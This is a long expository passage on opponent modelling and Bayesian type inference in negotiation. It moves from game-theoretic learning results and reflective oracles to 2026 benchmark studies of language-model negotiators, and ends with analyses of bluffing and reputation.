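Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDPs, introduced in 2005, represent these nested beliefs explicitly. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent that gets only noisy signals about its situation and assigns a probability to each possibility. In the interactive version, the possibilities also include what the other agents believe and how they decide. To keep the calculation finite, designers usually stop the nesting at a fixed level. A level-0 player doesn't model anyone, a level-1 player models its co-player as level 0, a level-2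 player models its co-player as level 1, and so on.

The simultaneous version of the ten-point game shows what can go wrong. If a level-0 player demands a random number, a level-1 player does equally well by demanding 5 or 6, as in the PSRO example. If it chooses 6, the level-2 player's best response is 4, the level-3 player's is 6, and the demands keep alternating at higher levels. Two level-3 players both demand 6 and get nothing. Two level-4 players both demand 4 and leave two points unclaimed. In both cases, each player wrongly assumes that the other reasons one level less deeply than it does. This would not happen if the level-1 player chose 5.

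Albrecht and colleagues note that interactive POMDPs are very general but need much more computation than models in which everyone can see the state and the moves. Researchers have extended Kalai and Lehrer's convergence result to interactive POMDPs, but if a co-player reasons at a level the player has not considered, the player's candidates still don't include the true one.

### Why prediction and best response can conflict

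Adding more candidates can't solve the problem completely, because any forecaster has to leave some strategies out. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, gives a short proof that no forecasting rule works against every strategy. For any rule that predicts whether a co-player will go left or right, there is a possible co-player that goes left whenever the rule gives left a probability of one half or less, and right otherwise. The rule's forecast for that co-player is off by at least one half every time.

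An agent that leaves some strategies out of its candidates could still succeed if no sensible co-player would use them, but the agent's own assumptions may make a sensible co-player use one. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player believes that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability. Unless its estimate makes the two options exactly equal, each player's best response is to show one side with certainty, and which side changes as the estimate changes. So neither player uses a fixed probability, although each is sure that the other does. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, compares this to each player being certain that it is more sophisticated than the other.

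He proves that this is a general problem by considering the set of strategies that each player thinks the other might use. Ideally, these sets would be learnable, consistent and diverse. They are learnable if the players' forecasts become accurate whenever both use strategies from the sets. They are consistent if each player has a strategy that is at least nearly a best response to its own belief and that its co-player considers possible. They are diverse, roughly, if a player who considers one strategy possible also considers simple variations on it possible, such as the same strategy with left and right swapped, and if both players consider strategies of similar complexity. In a large class of repeated games, no beliefs give sets with all three properties.

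The proof uses what Nachbar calls an "evil twin". For any strategy the agent might use, there is a co-player strategy that would give the agent reason to switch if the agent learned to predict it. In matching pennies, the evil twin of a strategy without randomness is one that beats it every round. A set that is both diverse and learnable contains the twin and lets the agent learn to predict it, so the agent's original strategy can't have been a best response. Accepting nearly optimal strategies does not remove the conflict.

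For matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games, the result holds however much the players care about the future. For other games, it holds only if the players are impatient enough and neither has an action that is always at least as good as the rest. The repeated ten-point demand game meets the second condition because the best demand depends on what the co-player demands. The Prisoner's Dilemma does not, because defecting is always better in a single round, so an impatient player can defect whatever it believes.

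Nachbar's theorem is consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's. Players in a Nash equilibrium who already know each other's strategies predict perfectly and respond optimally. But their beliefs then assume much of the equilibrium, and the learning theory was meant to explain how players reach one.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar's learning requirement is too strong. Players need to learn only the play that results when both respond optimally to their beliefs, and an evil twin may do as badly for itself as for the agent. In the demand game, for example, an agent that always demands 5 would have most reason for regret against a co-player that always demands nothing, but it has little need to prepare for such a co-player. With this weaker requirement, Norman finds beliefs that allow learning in many coordination games. The conflict remains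 in matching pennies, where the evil twin gains by beating the agent. Most negotiations are closer to coordination games in that both sides lose if they fail to agree. This gives some reason for hope, although bluffing can create the same conflict as in matching pennies.

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2012) reaches a negative result without assuming that the players are Bayesian. In its version of matching pennies, the prizes are things like an ice cream cone or a bag of chips, and neither player knows how much the other likes them. The players can use any learning rule based on the moves they observe.

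The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. Suppose player A's forecast leads her to show heads for certain. If player B forecasts well, he expects this and also chooses one side for certain. But for any pair of choices in matching pennies, one player would have done better to switch, so at least one forecast must have been wrong. Both can forecast well only if somebody randomises. A perfectly rational player randomises only if both options have exactly the same expected payoff, which for B would require his forecast to exactly balance how much he likes each of the four prizes. This has probability zero, because only finitely many forecasts are possible after a given number of rounds, while his tastes can take any value in a range.

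Foster and Young extend the proof to players who care about the future. If small random differences in taste are added to a two-player game like matching pennies, then with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles close to a Nash equilibrium. For any other finite game, adding normally distributed differences makes such a failure possible, though it may be unlikely. An outside observer might not notice the failure to predict. For example, when two players use fictitious play in matching pennies, they show heads with frequencies that approach the equilibrium, even though neither can predict the other's next move.

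The result depends on perfect rationality, so it doesn't apply to players who sometimes randomise between almost equally good options. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* considers players who respond almost optimally to a current hypothesis, test it often against recent moves and adopt a new one when it fails. These players are not strictly Bayesian, because they can abandon all their beliefs and start again. *Fixed points in mortal population games* discusses another proposal, infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent can hold a partial model that predicts some things but not others.

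### Reflective oracles

A strict Bayesian needs a candidate set that is large enough to be interesting and contains the best responses of agents who use that set. Finding such a set is called the grain-of-truth problem. The set of all computer programs seems large enough, but an agent that considers every program and responds optimally can't itself be a computer program, because the calculation never ends. Two such agents would each be missing from the other's candidate set. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideally intelligent agent, has this problem.

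Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, offer a mathematical solution. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", even about programs that consult the same oracle. It answers correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

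The random answers prevent a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether it is more likely to go left than right, then do the opposite. A definite yes would make it go right and a definite no would make it go left, so either answer would be false. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program goes left with probability exactly one half, in which case a random answer is allowed. Similarly, two perfectly rational players of matching pennies can predict each other correctly, with the oracle supplying the randomness that their payoffs alone would not determine.

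The candidate set can now contain every program that can consult the oracle. An agent can use the oracle to work out its best response to a belief over this set, so the agent belongs to the set too. Leike and colleagues used this construction in 2016 to give AIXI-like agents a grain of truth about one another.

No real computer can run a reflective oracle exactly, so this result shows that consistent mutual prediction is possible but doesn't give a practical way to achieve it. The oracle also supplies some of the coordination that Nachbar found hidden in other solutions. If two players of the demand game respond optimally to each other, one oracle can be consistent with demands of 5 and 5, and another with demands of 7 and 3. Agents that consult the same oracle therefore share a basis for expecting the same pair of demands, which two strangers may lack.

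### Agents that predict their own actions

In the methods described so far, an agent forecasts its co-player and then chooses its own move freely. It learns nothing about the co-player from that choice until the co-player has had a chance to react. By contrast, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, propose "embedded Bayesian agents", whose hypotheses describe whole "universes" that include the agent itself. The agent therefore has to predict its own actions as well as everything it will observe.

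This lets an agent treat its own behaviour as evidence about others. Two AI systems may be copies of the same model, or may have arrived at similar solutions to the same task. An agent that notices the resemblance can reason that a similar agent in a similar position will probably make the same choice it does. Earlier work on cooperation between similar programs often assumed that they could read each other's code, whereas an embedded agent can infer the similarity from experience.

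The test case is the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two identical copies of an agent play each other once, without communicating. Take the payoffs used before: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector whose partner gets 0. Suppose the agent isn't certain that its co-player is a copy, and has these beliefs about what the two of them will do:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
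|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Agent defects | 0.1 | 0.4 |

An agent that follows evidential decision theory chooses the action it would most like to learn it had taken. If it learned that it had cooperated, it would give its co-player an 80% chance of having done the same, so cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If it learned that it had defected, that chance would be 20%, and defecting has an expected payoff of only 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, so the agent cooperates.

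Under causal decision theory, the agent considers only what its action would cause. It can't influence its co-player's choice, so it uses the overall probability of 50% whichever action it is considering. Cooperating is then worth 1.5 and defecting 3, so the agent defects. The same beliefs lead to opposite choices because the two theories use different probabilities.

The case for defecting is that it gives a higher payoff whatever the co-player does. A defector gets 5 instead of 3 if the co-player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. A causal theorist would call it wishful thinking to cooperate for the sake of good news about the co-player, since cooperating doesn't change what the co-player does. The case for cooperating is that two exact copies can't make different choices, so the only possible outcomes are 3 each and 1 each, and agents who reason evidentially get 3. The causal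 theorist can reply that the payoff of 3 comes from having a cooperative twin, and that a player with such a twin would get even more by defecting, but no player facing an exact copy can ever get that extra payoff.

Classical game theory follows the causal view and recommends defection. Meulemans and colleagues argue that evidential reasoning is the rational choice for an agent that is part of the world it predicts. They also cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who constructed cases in which causal decision theory makes an agent's choices inconsistent over time. Their mathematics can show how embedded agents behave, but whether to call that behaviour rational remains a philosophical question.

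Even an evidential agent cooperates only if the resemblance is strong enough. If the co-player makes the same choice as the agent with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5 − 4q, so cooperating is better only when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two copies of one model might well meet this condition, but a buyer and a seller with different aims and designs might not. A co-player could also fake a resemblance to win the agent's cooperation. The theories disagree less in ordinary bargaining, where each side sees and replies to the other's offers, because one side's concession can then cause the other to concede.

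Meulemans and colleagues give their agents a grain of truth by using reflective oracles and a prior over all computable universes that favours simple ones. A universe with two similar agents takes less information to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because much of one agent's description also applies to the other. The agent therefore has some reason to expect its co-player to be similar to itself before it has seen any moves.

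Embedded agents with a grain of truth provably come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions are correlated with those of others. This result has the same weakness as Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, because experience corrects only beliefs about what actually happens. An agent that always defects may wrongly believe that its co-player would defect even if it cooperated, and it will never see evidence that could correct this belief.

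## How well do language models infer the other side's type in negotiation?

Negotiators usually talk as well as exchange offers, and a remark such as "we could be flexible on delivery" can reveal priorities that no single offer shows. Large language models can interpret such remarks and conduct negotiations. In tests published in 2026, they inferred something about what a co-player wanted but were much worse at judging how it bargained. Giving them correct beliefs about the co-player often did little to improve their offers.

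### Words as evidence

To use a message in Bayes' rule, an agent needs the probability that each type would have sent it. The Conceder, Hardliner and Matcher in the ten-point game have only a few possible moves, so a designer can write these probabilities down. Nobody can do this for every possible sentence, but a language model can either translate each message into one of a few standard signals or rate how well the conversation fits each type.

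A co-player can also misrepresent its preferences with much less risk in messages than in offers, for example by saying that it cares about delivery when it doesn't. If it makes an offer that asks for the wrong things, the other side may accept.

Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, took the translation route. Their agent uses GPT-4.1 to reduce each message to a target and a stance. The target is an issue, an option within an issue, or a comparison between two of either, and the stance is an attitude such as "prefer" or "oppose". The agent then computes the signal's likelihood with Luce's choice axiom, a rule from psychology that makes the probability of choosing something proportional to its weight. Under a hypothesis h that gives issue i the weight w_i, the probability of a message in favour of issue x is:

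P(message favours x | h) = w_x ÷ Σ_i w_i

For offers, the agent uses the bell-curve likelihood of Hindriks and Tykhonov, which assumes a known rate of concession. It multiplies the two:

P(h | offer, message) ∝ P(offer | h) × P(message | h) × P(h)

In the earlier price-and-delivery example, the co-player's offer in round 4 was 7.4 times as likely if price mattered more to it, which made the agent 88% sure that it did. If the co-player adds "price is what counts for us", a message it would send with probability 2/3 if price mattered more and 1/3 otherwise, the odds double to 14.8 to 1 and the agent becomes 94% sure.

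Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that offers and messages are independent once the co-player's priorities are known. This is doubtful when a message only explains the offer it comes with. Repetition causes a similar problem. If each claim doubles the odds, an agent that counts the same claim five times raises them by a factor of 32 from messages alone.

The formula also assumes that co-players tell the truth. Konishi and colleagues suggest adding a measure of reliability in later work. If the agent thought there was a 20% chance that the co-player had deliberately named the wrong issue, the message would multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 2, and at 50% it would not change the odds.

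Konishi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated dispute over a sports facility, with six parties, five issues and 24 rounds. Only three of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to everyone. The table shows averages over 500 negotiations, with error measured as the leading party's mean squared error in estimating the others' scores.

| How parties estimate preferences | Error | Unanimous deals, only the leader estimates | Unanimous deals, all six estimate |
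|---|---|---|---|
| Offers and messages | 159 | 46% | 62% |
| Offers only | 189 | 45% | 56% |
| Language model guesses the scores directly | 163 | 40% | 32% |

Without explicit estimates, the parties reached a unanimous deal 37% of the time. Messages made the estimates more accurate on average, but gave the leader almost no benefit when it was the only party estimating. When all six parties estimated, adding messages to offers produced more unanimous deals but slightly fewer deals that satisfied at least five parties, including the two with a veto (89%, against 92% with offers alone).

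The direct guesses were nearly as accurate as the combined method's, but led to far fewer deals. Konishi and colleagues point out that the combined method's errors were more evenly spread across the parties, which probably helped when a deal had to suit everyone. Average accuracy therefore doesn't fully predict how useful an estimate will be.

### Distilling a posterior

In *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, Cui and Lin (2026) had a language model rate types directly. They used CaSiNo, a collection of 1,030 conversations in which two people divide packages of food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Each person privately ranks the three items, so there are only six possible rankings. A package of the person's first choice is worth 5 points, the second 4 and the third 3.

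Their "teacher" system asks a language model how compatible the conversation is with each ranking θ. It turns the answers into weights L, which take the place of the likelihoods in Bayes' rule:

P_t(θ) ∝ L_t(θ) × P_{t−1}(θ)

For every possible division, a planner then adds the agent's points to the points it expects the co-player to get, averaged over the six rankings. The system uses these totals to decide whether to accept an offer and what to propose.

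Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the output of another system, the teacher. Cui and Lin trained a student to write out the teacher's six probabilities, followed by an action and a message. The student does this in a single pass, while the teacher scores and plans separately. Both build on a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, so the student is no smaller than its teacher, though it is much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter model they tested it against.

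A Brier score measured the error in the models' beliefs. It is the average squared difference between the six stated probabilities and the truth, where the correct ranking counts as 1 and the others as 0. A model that is certain of the correct ranking scores 0, and one that is certain of a wrong ranking scores 0.333. The test covered 1,054 turns from 150 conversations that the models hadn't trained on.

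| Source of the belief | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.085 |
| Student | 0.114 |
| Keyword rules | 0.134 |
| Equal probability for all six rankings | 0.139 |
| Model trained directly on the correct rankings | 0.163 |
| Teacher that rates only the newest message (best setting) | 0.176 |
| Prompted 70-billion-parameter model | 0.194 |

The large model didn't output probabilities, so Cui and Lin asked it for a ranking five times and used the share of votes each ranking received. Five votes give a rough estimate, but the sampling noise adds at most about 0.03 to the expected score. Even without this noise, the large model would have done worse than an agent that ignored the conversation.

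Overconfidence explains how a model can beat chance and still score badly. The model trained directly on the correct rankings picked the right one 45% of the time, far above the 17% expected by chance, but it gave too much probability to its wrong answers. The student was also overconfident, but less so. It gave the ranking it rated most likely an average probability of 73%, and that ranking was right 52% of the time.

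The teacher is also less Bayesian than its formula implies. A textbook update scores only the newest message and multiplies the previous belief by the result. When Cui and Lin tried this, the belief became worse than a uniform one and kept getting worse as the conversation went on. The version that worked rereads the whole conversation at every turn, so the language model, more than the formula, combines the evidence.

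The student's stated beliefs also had little effect on its actions. When Cui and Lin replaced its probabilities with certainty in the correct ranking before it chose an action, the action changed on only 1.5% of turns. Replacing them with certainty in a wrong ranking changed it on 1.8%. A person reading the stated belief would learn what the student had inferred about the co-player, but not why it accepted or refused a deal. The teacher doesn't have this problem because its planner calculates directly from the posterior.

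Both methods infer a co-player's priorities, not its whole strategy. Knowing that a co-player ranks food over water isn't enough to determine how quickly it will concede, whether it is bluffing, or when it will walk away. Konishi and colleagues' agent assumes a pattern of concession rather than learning one, and neither system estimates the worst deal a co-player would accept.

### A test with known types

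When two language models negotiate with each other, researchers can't determine exactly what each should have inferred about the other, because neither follows a written strategy. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, avoided this problem by building TERMS-Bench, in which every co-player is a simulator with known rules. Each of 13 language models bargained over a single price in 1,800 negotiations, half as buyer and half as seller. In a third of the negotiations, no price was acceptable to both sides.

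The co-player's type has three parts: its reservation price, its urgency on a scale from 0 to 1, and its stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. A seller that makes a new offer sets its price by this rule:

new price = last price − λ × (last price − reservation price) + noise

The fraction λ rises with urgency and is higher for conciliatory sellers than for aggressive ones. It falls when the agent has just made a large concession, which slows the seller down. Another formula gives the chance that the co-player accepts an offer. GPT-5.2 then puts the co-player's move into words without changing it.

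Even in this simple setting, values and strategy are hard to separate. A seller that drops its price from 80 to 74 could have a reservation price of 50 and a λ of 0.2, or a reservation price of 60 and a λ of 0.3. Without noise, the next price would be 69.2 in the first case and 69.8 in the second.

The models reported their estimates of the other side's type as they played. Zhang and colleagues scored the reservation price estimates by absolute error as a share of the permitted price range, the urgency estimates by absolute error, and the stance estimates by a Brier score from 0 to 1. The overall belief error is the average of the three. The last column shows the share of the available gain that the model won when a deal was possible, with no deal counted as zero.

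| Model | Reservation price error | Urgency error | Stance error | Overall belief error | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.112 | 0.200 | 0.324 | 0.212 | 60% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.106 | 0.221 | 0.326 | 0.218 | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.125 | 0.223 | 0.337 | 0.228 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.118 | 0.243 | 0.325 | 0.229 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.126 | 0.262 | 0.337 | 0.242 | 53% |
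| GPT-4o-mini | 0.215 | 0.192 | 0.345 | 0.251 | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.117 | 0.344 | 0.352 | 0.271 | 64% |

Claude Opus 4.6 won the largest share, 69.4%, with an overall belief error of 0.222. GPT-5.5 won 61% with an error of 0.228.

None of the models in the table had a stance error much below 0.333, the error an agent would get by giving each stance a probability of one third, and several did worse. The stance they rated most likely was correct 39% to 46% of the time, which suggests that they picked up a little information but were overconfident in it. Most models' estimates of reservation prices were off by 11 to 13 points on a range of 100. That is about half the typical gap between the buyer's and seller's limits, which was around 25 points when a deal was possible.

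Every leading model's belief error stayed flat or grew over ten rounds, whereas a Bayesian agent whose candidate types include the true one should improve on average. The models' lack of improvement could partly be a selection effect, since only difficult negotiations reach the later rounds.

More accurate beliefs were only weakly associated with better deals. Grok 4.20 had the lowest belief error but won a middling share of the gain, slightly less than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest error. GPT-4o-mini had the best urgency estimates in the table but was by far the weakest negotiator. A simple rule that conceded 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with each offer won 39% of the gain, twice as much as GPT-4o-mini.

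The co-players' messages hurt the models' results. Some groups of co-players accurately signaled their stance in words, while matching groups kept their wording neutral. All 13 models won less from the groups that signaled their stance, by 0.9% to 7.2% of the available gain, and for nine models the loss was too large to attribute to chance. When Zhang and colleagues removed the messages altogether, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 each won about 4% more of the gain on the deals they made.

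Free evidence can't lower the expected payoff of an agent that updates and plans correctly against a simulator like this one, so the models must have misused the evidence. Zhang and colleagues think that warm messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made their bargaining brittle.

### Failing to infer or failing to act

To find out where the models went wrong, Zhang and colleagues ran them under three conditions. In the first, a model relied on its own inference. In the second, it also received a summary of the exact Bayesian posterior every round: the expected reservation price with a 90% range, the expected urgency, the probability of each stance, and a measure of the remaining uncertainty. In the third, it received the co-player's true type.

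They compared the results with a planner that knows the simulator's rules and calculates the best move from the exact posterior. The gap between a model's ordinary payoff and the planner's then splits into three parts:

planner − own inference = (posterior supplied − own inference) + (type revealed − posterior supplied) + (planner − type revealed)

The table gives each part as a percentage of the whole gap.

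| Model | Gain from the exact posterior | Further gain from the true type | Remaining gap to the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | about 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

GPT-4o-mini's problem was acting on information about the co-player. It gained almost nothing even from knowing the co-player's exact reservation price, though a competent seller who knows the buyer's limit should be able to ask for slightly less. The stronger models could use a known type well. With the type known, Claude Opus 4.7 even beat the planner, which has only probabilities to work from.

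Claude Opus 4.7 had something to learn about its co-players, since its stance estimates were barely better than a uniform guess. Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding otherwise from the first column, because correct beliefs may have little effect on the best move, or a model may not know how to use them.

The planner's result helps to decide between these explanations. The planner uses the same posterior that the models received in the second condition. Even with that posterior, Claude Opus 4.7 still had 99% of the gap to close, and Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6 each had 82%. The posterior therefore contained enough information for much better play, but the models couldn't turn its probabilities into a good price.

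The models were at a disadvantage because they received only labels and numbers such as "neutral, urgency 0.6", while the planner has information about how each type responds to every offer.

Another experiment suggests that this handicap explains only part of the gap. With messages switched off, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the simulator's equations and the co-player's behavioural group, urgency and stance, but not its reservation price. GPT-5's share of the gain rose from 56% to 64%, an increase about a fifth as large as the one from revealing everything. GPT-4o-mini did worse with the extra information.

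These results are for models available in May 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (August 2026) compared language models with a Bayesian equilibrium in a supply-chain negotiation with private information. More capable models captured more of the possible gain and were better at avoiding contracts that would lose them money. This suggests that models improve as they become more capable, but the evidence is about outcomes, and the TERMS-Bench results show that outcomes can be only loosely related to a model's beliefs about the other side.

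Training can also change how easily others can infer a language model's type. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) studied a small model whose opening offers as a buyer averaged 95.6% of its private limit before special training. A seller who knew this could infer from an opening offer of $95.60 that the buyer would pay about $100. After reinforcement learning, the model made much lower opening offers, which no longer revealed its limit. A seller still using the old rule would infer a limit of about $63 from an opening offer of $60, however much the buyer could pay. An agent's likelihoods can become outdated whenever its co-player's developer releases a new version.

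### Learning over repeated negotiations

An agent that negotiates with the same co-player many times can learn from complete negotiations, or episodes, as well as from single moves. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, a Google Research study, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) first asked whether the agent needs to learn about its co-player at all. It would not need to if one strategy were best against everybody, because it could learn that strategy in advance.

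They prove that no such strategy exists in their two negotiation games. For example, a co-player might give a generous deal only to someone who opens with one particular sentence. Any fixed strategy rarely uses most of the sentences available to it, so some co-player of this kind will defeat it. Real co-players are less peculiar, but a test of seven prompts gave a similar result. The prompts told a model to be, for example, cunning, desperate, fully rational or concerned with fairness, and none was consistently best against the others.

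The next experiment tested whether a language model adapts just from seeing earlier episodes. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, played 20 episodes as buyer and seller, with the full record of earlier episodes in view. In most pairings of the seven prompts, the average reward was about the same in the last five episodes as in the first five.

Liu and colleagues' remedy adapts smooth fictitious play. Like ordinary fictitious play, it forecasts the co-player's moves from their past frequencies, but it adds some random noise to the expected payoffs before choosing a response:

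P(b) = number of times the co-player chose b ÷ number of past episodes

choice = the move a with the highest value of Σ_b P(b) × r(a, b) + η × ε(a)

Here r(a, b) is the agent's payoff when it plays a and the co-player plays b, ε(a) is a random number drawn separately for each move, and η sets the amount of noise. If the co-player in the simultaneous ten-point game has demanded 5 in seven episodes and 7 in three, demanding 5 has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, and demanding 3 yields a certain 3. Ordinary fictitious play always demands 5 here, but the smooth version occasionally demands 3, which makes the agent harder for the co-player to predict and exploit.

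The noise also guarantees a limit on the agent's regret, which is the difference between what the agent earned and what the best single strategy would have earned against the same moves by the co-player. If η shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the episode number, expected total regret over T episodes grows no faster than √T. Average regret per episode therefore falls towards zero, even if the co-player keeps changing its strategy. But this measure takes the co-player's moves as given, so an agent that always defects in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has no regret, even if its defection is what stopped the co-player from cooperating.

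With Bayesian updating over types, an agent infers which of several complete strategies its co-player is using, whereas with fictitious play it tracks the co-player's average behaviour. The difference matters if, for example, a company sends a Conceder to half its negotiations and a Hardliner to the other half. If the Conceder holds firm after a concession with probability 0.2 and the Hardliner with probability 0.9, an agent that tracks only the average will always predict a hold with probability 0.55. A Bayesian agent with both types in its candidate set starts with the same forecast, but after one hold it raises the probability of another to 0.77.

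Counting doesn't work for conversations, because people and language models rarely repeat a message exactly. Liu and colleagues therefore have a second language model read the earlier episodes, summarise the co-player's habits and play the co-player in simulations. Before each move, the agent comes up with five approaches and writes a message and offer for each. It simulates the rest of the negotiation for all five against the imitation co-player, then makes the move that led to the highest reward. The imitation also reads the current conversation, so unlike a count, it can respond to events in the current episode. Liu and colleagues instruct it to predict a reaction that favours the agent when it is unsure how the co-player would react, which encourages the agent to try new approaches.

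The accuracy of the imitation limits the quality of the plan. Liu and colleagues prove that the error in a simulated payoff is at most the sum of the imitation's errors at each of the co-player's remaining moves. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1 and five moves left, an error of 0.05 per move could change the simulated payoff by up to 0.25.

The method improved on ordinary prompting for Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, both as buyer and as seller in a buyer–seller game and in a resource-exchange game. The gains varied a lot. As a seller, Qwen3 gained 18.5 ± 2.5 points of reward, while Claude Sonnet 4 gained 2.8 ± 2.1, which is weak evidence that the method helped it. Choices based on the imitation matched those based on the real co-player more often as the episodes accumulated, so at least some of the benefit came from learning about the co-player.

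Asking a model to think for longer was less reliable than simulating the other player, and sometimes lowered the model's reward. Liu and colleagues also tried a single long prompt that told the model to imagine the five simulations itself, but running them separately did better in 11 of 12 comparisons. In the resource game, where both players can gain by trading what they value less, their combined reward was highest when each simulated the other.

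## Who can exploit whom when one side predicts the other?

An agent that knows a co-player's type can help both sides by avoiding failed deals, but it also knows which co-players will settle for less. Both effects appear in the last offer of the ten-point game. As before, the agent offers everyone 5 points if it doesn't know their type. If it does, it offers 3 to a Conceder, 5 to a Matcher and 7 to a Hardliner.

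| | Conceder | Hardliner | Matcher | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deals, type unknown | 100% | 30% | 95% | 84.5% |
| Deals, type known | 80% | 100% | 95% | 88.5% |
| Agent's payoff, type unknown | 5.00 | 1.50 | 4.75 | 4.23 |
| Agent's payoff, type known | 5.60 | 3.00 | 4.75 | 4.83 |
| Co-player's payoff, type unknown | 5.00 | 1.50 | 4.75 | 4.23 |
| Co-player's payoff, type known | 2.40 | 7.00 | 4.75 | 4.03 |

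The agent gains 0.60 points on average and its co-players lose 0.20, so the total rises. But the Conceder's payoff falls by more than half. All Conceders would have accepted 5, but a fifth of them now end up with no deal because the agent earns more by risking a refusal.

Half of the agent's gain requires taking nothing from Conceders. If it used its knowledge only to raise its offer to Hardliners and still offered everyone else 5, it would make a deal 98.5% of the time and earn 4.53 points, and no co-player would be worse off. The other half, 0.30 points, comes from exploiting Conceders.

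### When a Conceder holds firm

An agent usually has to infer its co-player's type from behaviour, which the co-player can change. After the co-player holds firm twice, the agent is 78% sure that it faces a Hardliner and offers 7 points. Bluffing carries no penalty in this example, so a Conceder that knows this can hold firm twice and collect 7 points instead of the 5 it would be offered if it conceded.

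The agent's expected payoff now depends on whether Conceders bluff:

| Agent's plan | Conceders behave as usual | All Conceders copy the Hardliner |
|---|---|---|
| Always offer 5 | 4.23 | 4.23 |
| Concede twice, offer 7 after two holds and 5 otherwise | 4.38 | 3.61 |

Against bluffers, the agent would do better to ignore the evidence. Responding to two holds stops being worthwhile once about 20% of Conceders bluff.

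An agent that expects every Conceder to copy the Hardliner can correct its likelihoods. After two holds, its posterior is then 0.68 for the Conceder, 0.27 for the Hardliner and 0.05 for the Matcher. Offering 5 is best again, with an expected payoff of 4.03 points, against 3 for offering 7. Bluffing Conceders gain nothing from holding firm, but a real Hardliner refuses that offer 70% of the time. The agent's overall average returns to 4.23, the same as if it had never observed the co-player.

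### A reputation for toughness

A bluff can be worth much more when later co-players will see it. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) studies a monopolist that faces a series of possible competitors, each of which decides whether to enter its market. The monopolist can respond to entry by giving way or fighting a price war. In one case, a competitor that enters gets 0.5 if the monopolist gives way and −0.5 if it fights. An ordinary monopolist gets 0 by giving way and −1 by fighting, but more than 1 whenever a competitor stays out.

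If everyone knows that the monopolist is ordinary, its threats don't work. The monopolist has no reason to fight the last entrant, because there are no later entrants to deter. The second-to-last entrant can work this out, so it enters too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier entrant. The economist Reinhard Selten called this the chain-store paradox, because it seems obvious that a real chain store would fight early on to scare off the rest.

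Kreps and Wilson added a small probability that the monopolist is a tough type, which prefers fighting to giving way. With n competitors left, including the one now deciding, a competitor stays out if it puts the probability of a tough monopolist above (1/2)^n. Suppose there are 20 competitors and the prior is 10%. The threshold is 6.25% with four left and 12.5% with three left, so the first 17 stay out. An ordinary monopolist earns a total payoff of more than 17 from them without having to fight.

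The 18th competitor enters. An ordinary monopolist fights with probability one third, so the total chance of a fight is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4, low enough to make entry worthwhile. If the monopolist fights, the probability that it is tough rises from 10% to 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 25%, which leaves the 19th competitor indifferent between entering and staying out. If it doesn't fight, everyone knows that it is ordinary and the remaining competitors enter.

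The competitors in this equilibrium apply Bayes' rule correctly, with the right prior and likelihoods, and still give an ordinary monopolist almost everything a tough one could get. They learn nothing from the first 17 rounds because nobody tests the monopolist, which would be too expensive for any one of them.

### When both sides may be obstinate

In a negotiation, each side can pretend to be tough. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) analysed what happens when each player might be an obstinate type that always demands the same share and rejects anything less. A rational player picks an obstinate type to imitate. If the two demands add up to more than there is to share, each player waits for the other to give in, which game theorists call a war of attrition.

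Suppose both players demand 7 of the ten points, each has a 10% chance of being obstinate, and a deal loses value at a rate of 5% a day. A rational player could give in now and get 3 points, so waiting a day costs it about 0.15 points. It will wait only if the other player is likely enough to give in, which would bring it 7 points, or 4 more. The two balance if the other player concedes at a rate of 3.75% a day, since 0.0375 × 4 = 0.15. In general, player 1's concession rate has to be:

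λ₁ = r₂ × (10 − d₁) ÷ (d₁ + d₂ − 10)

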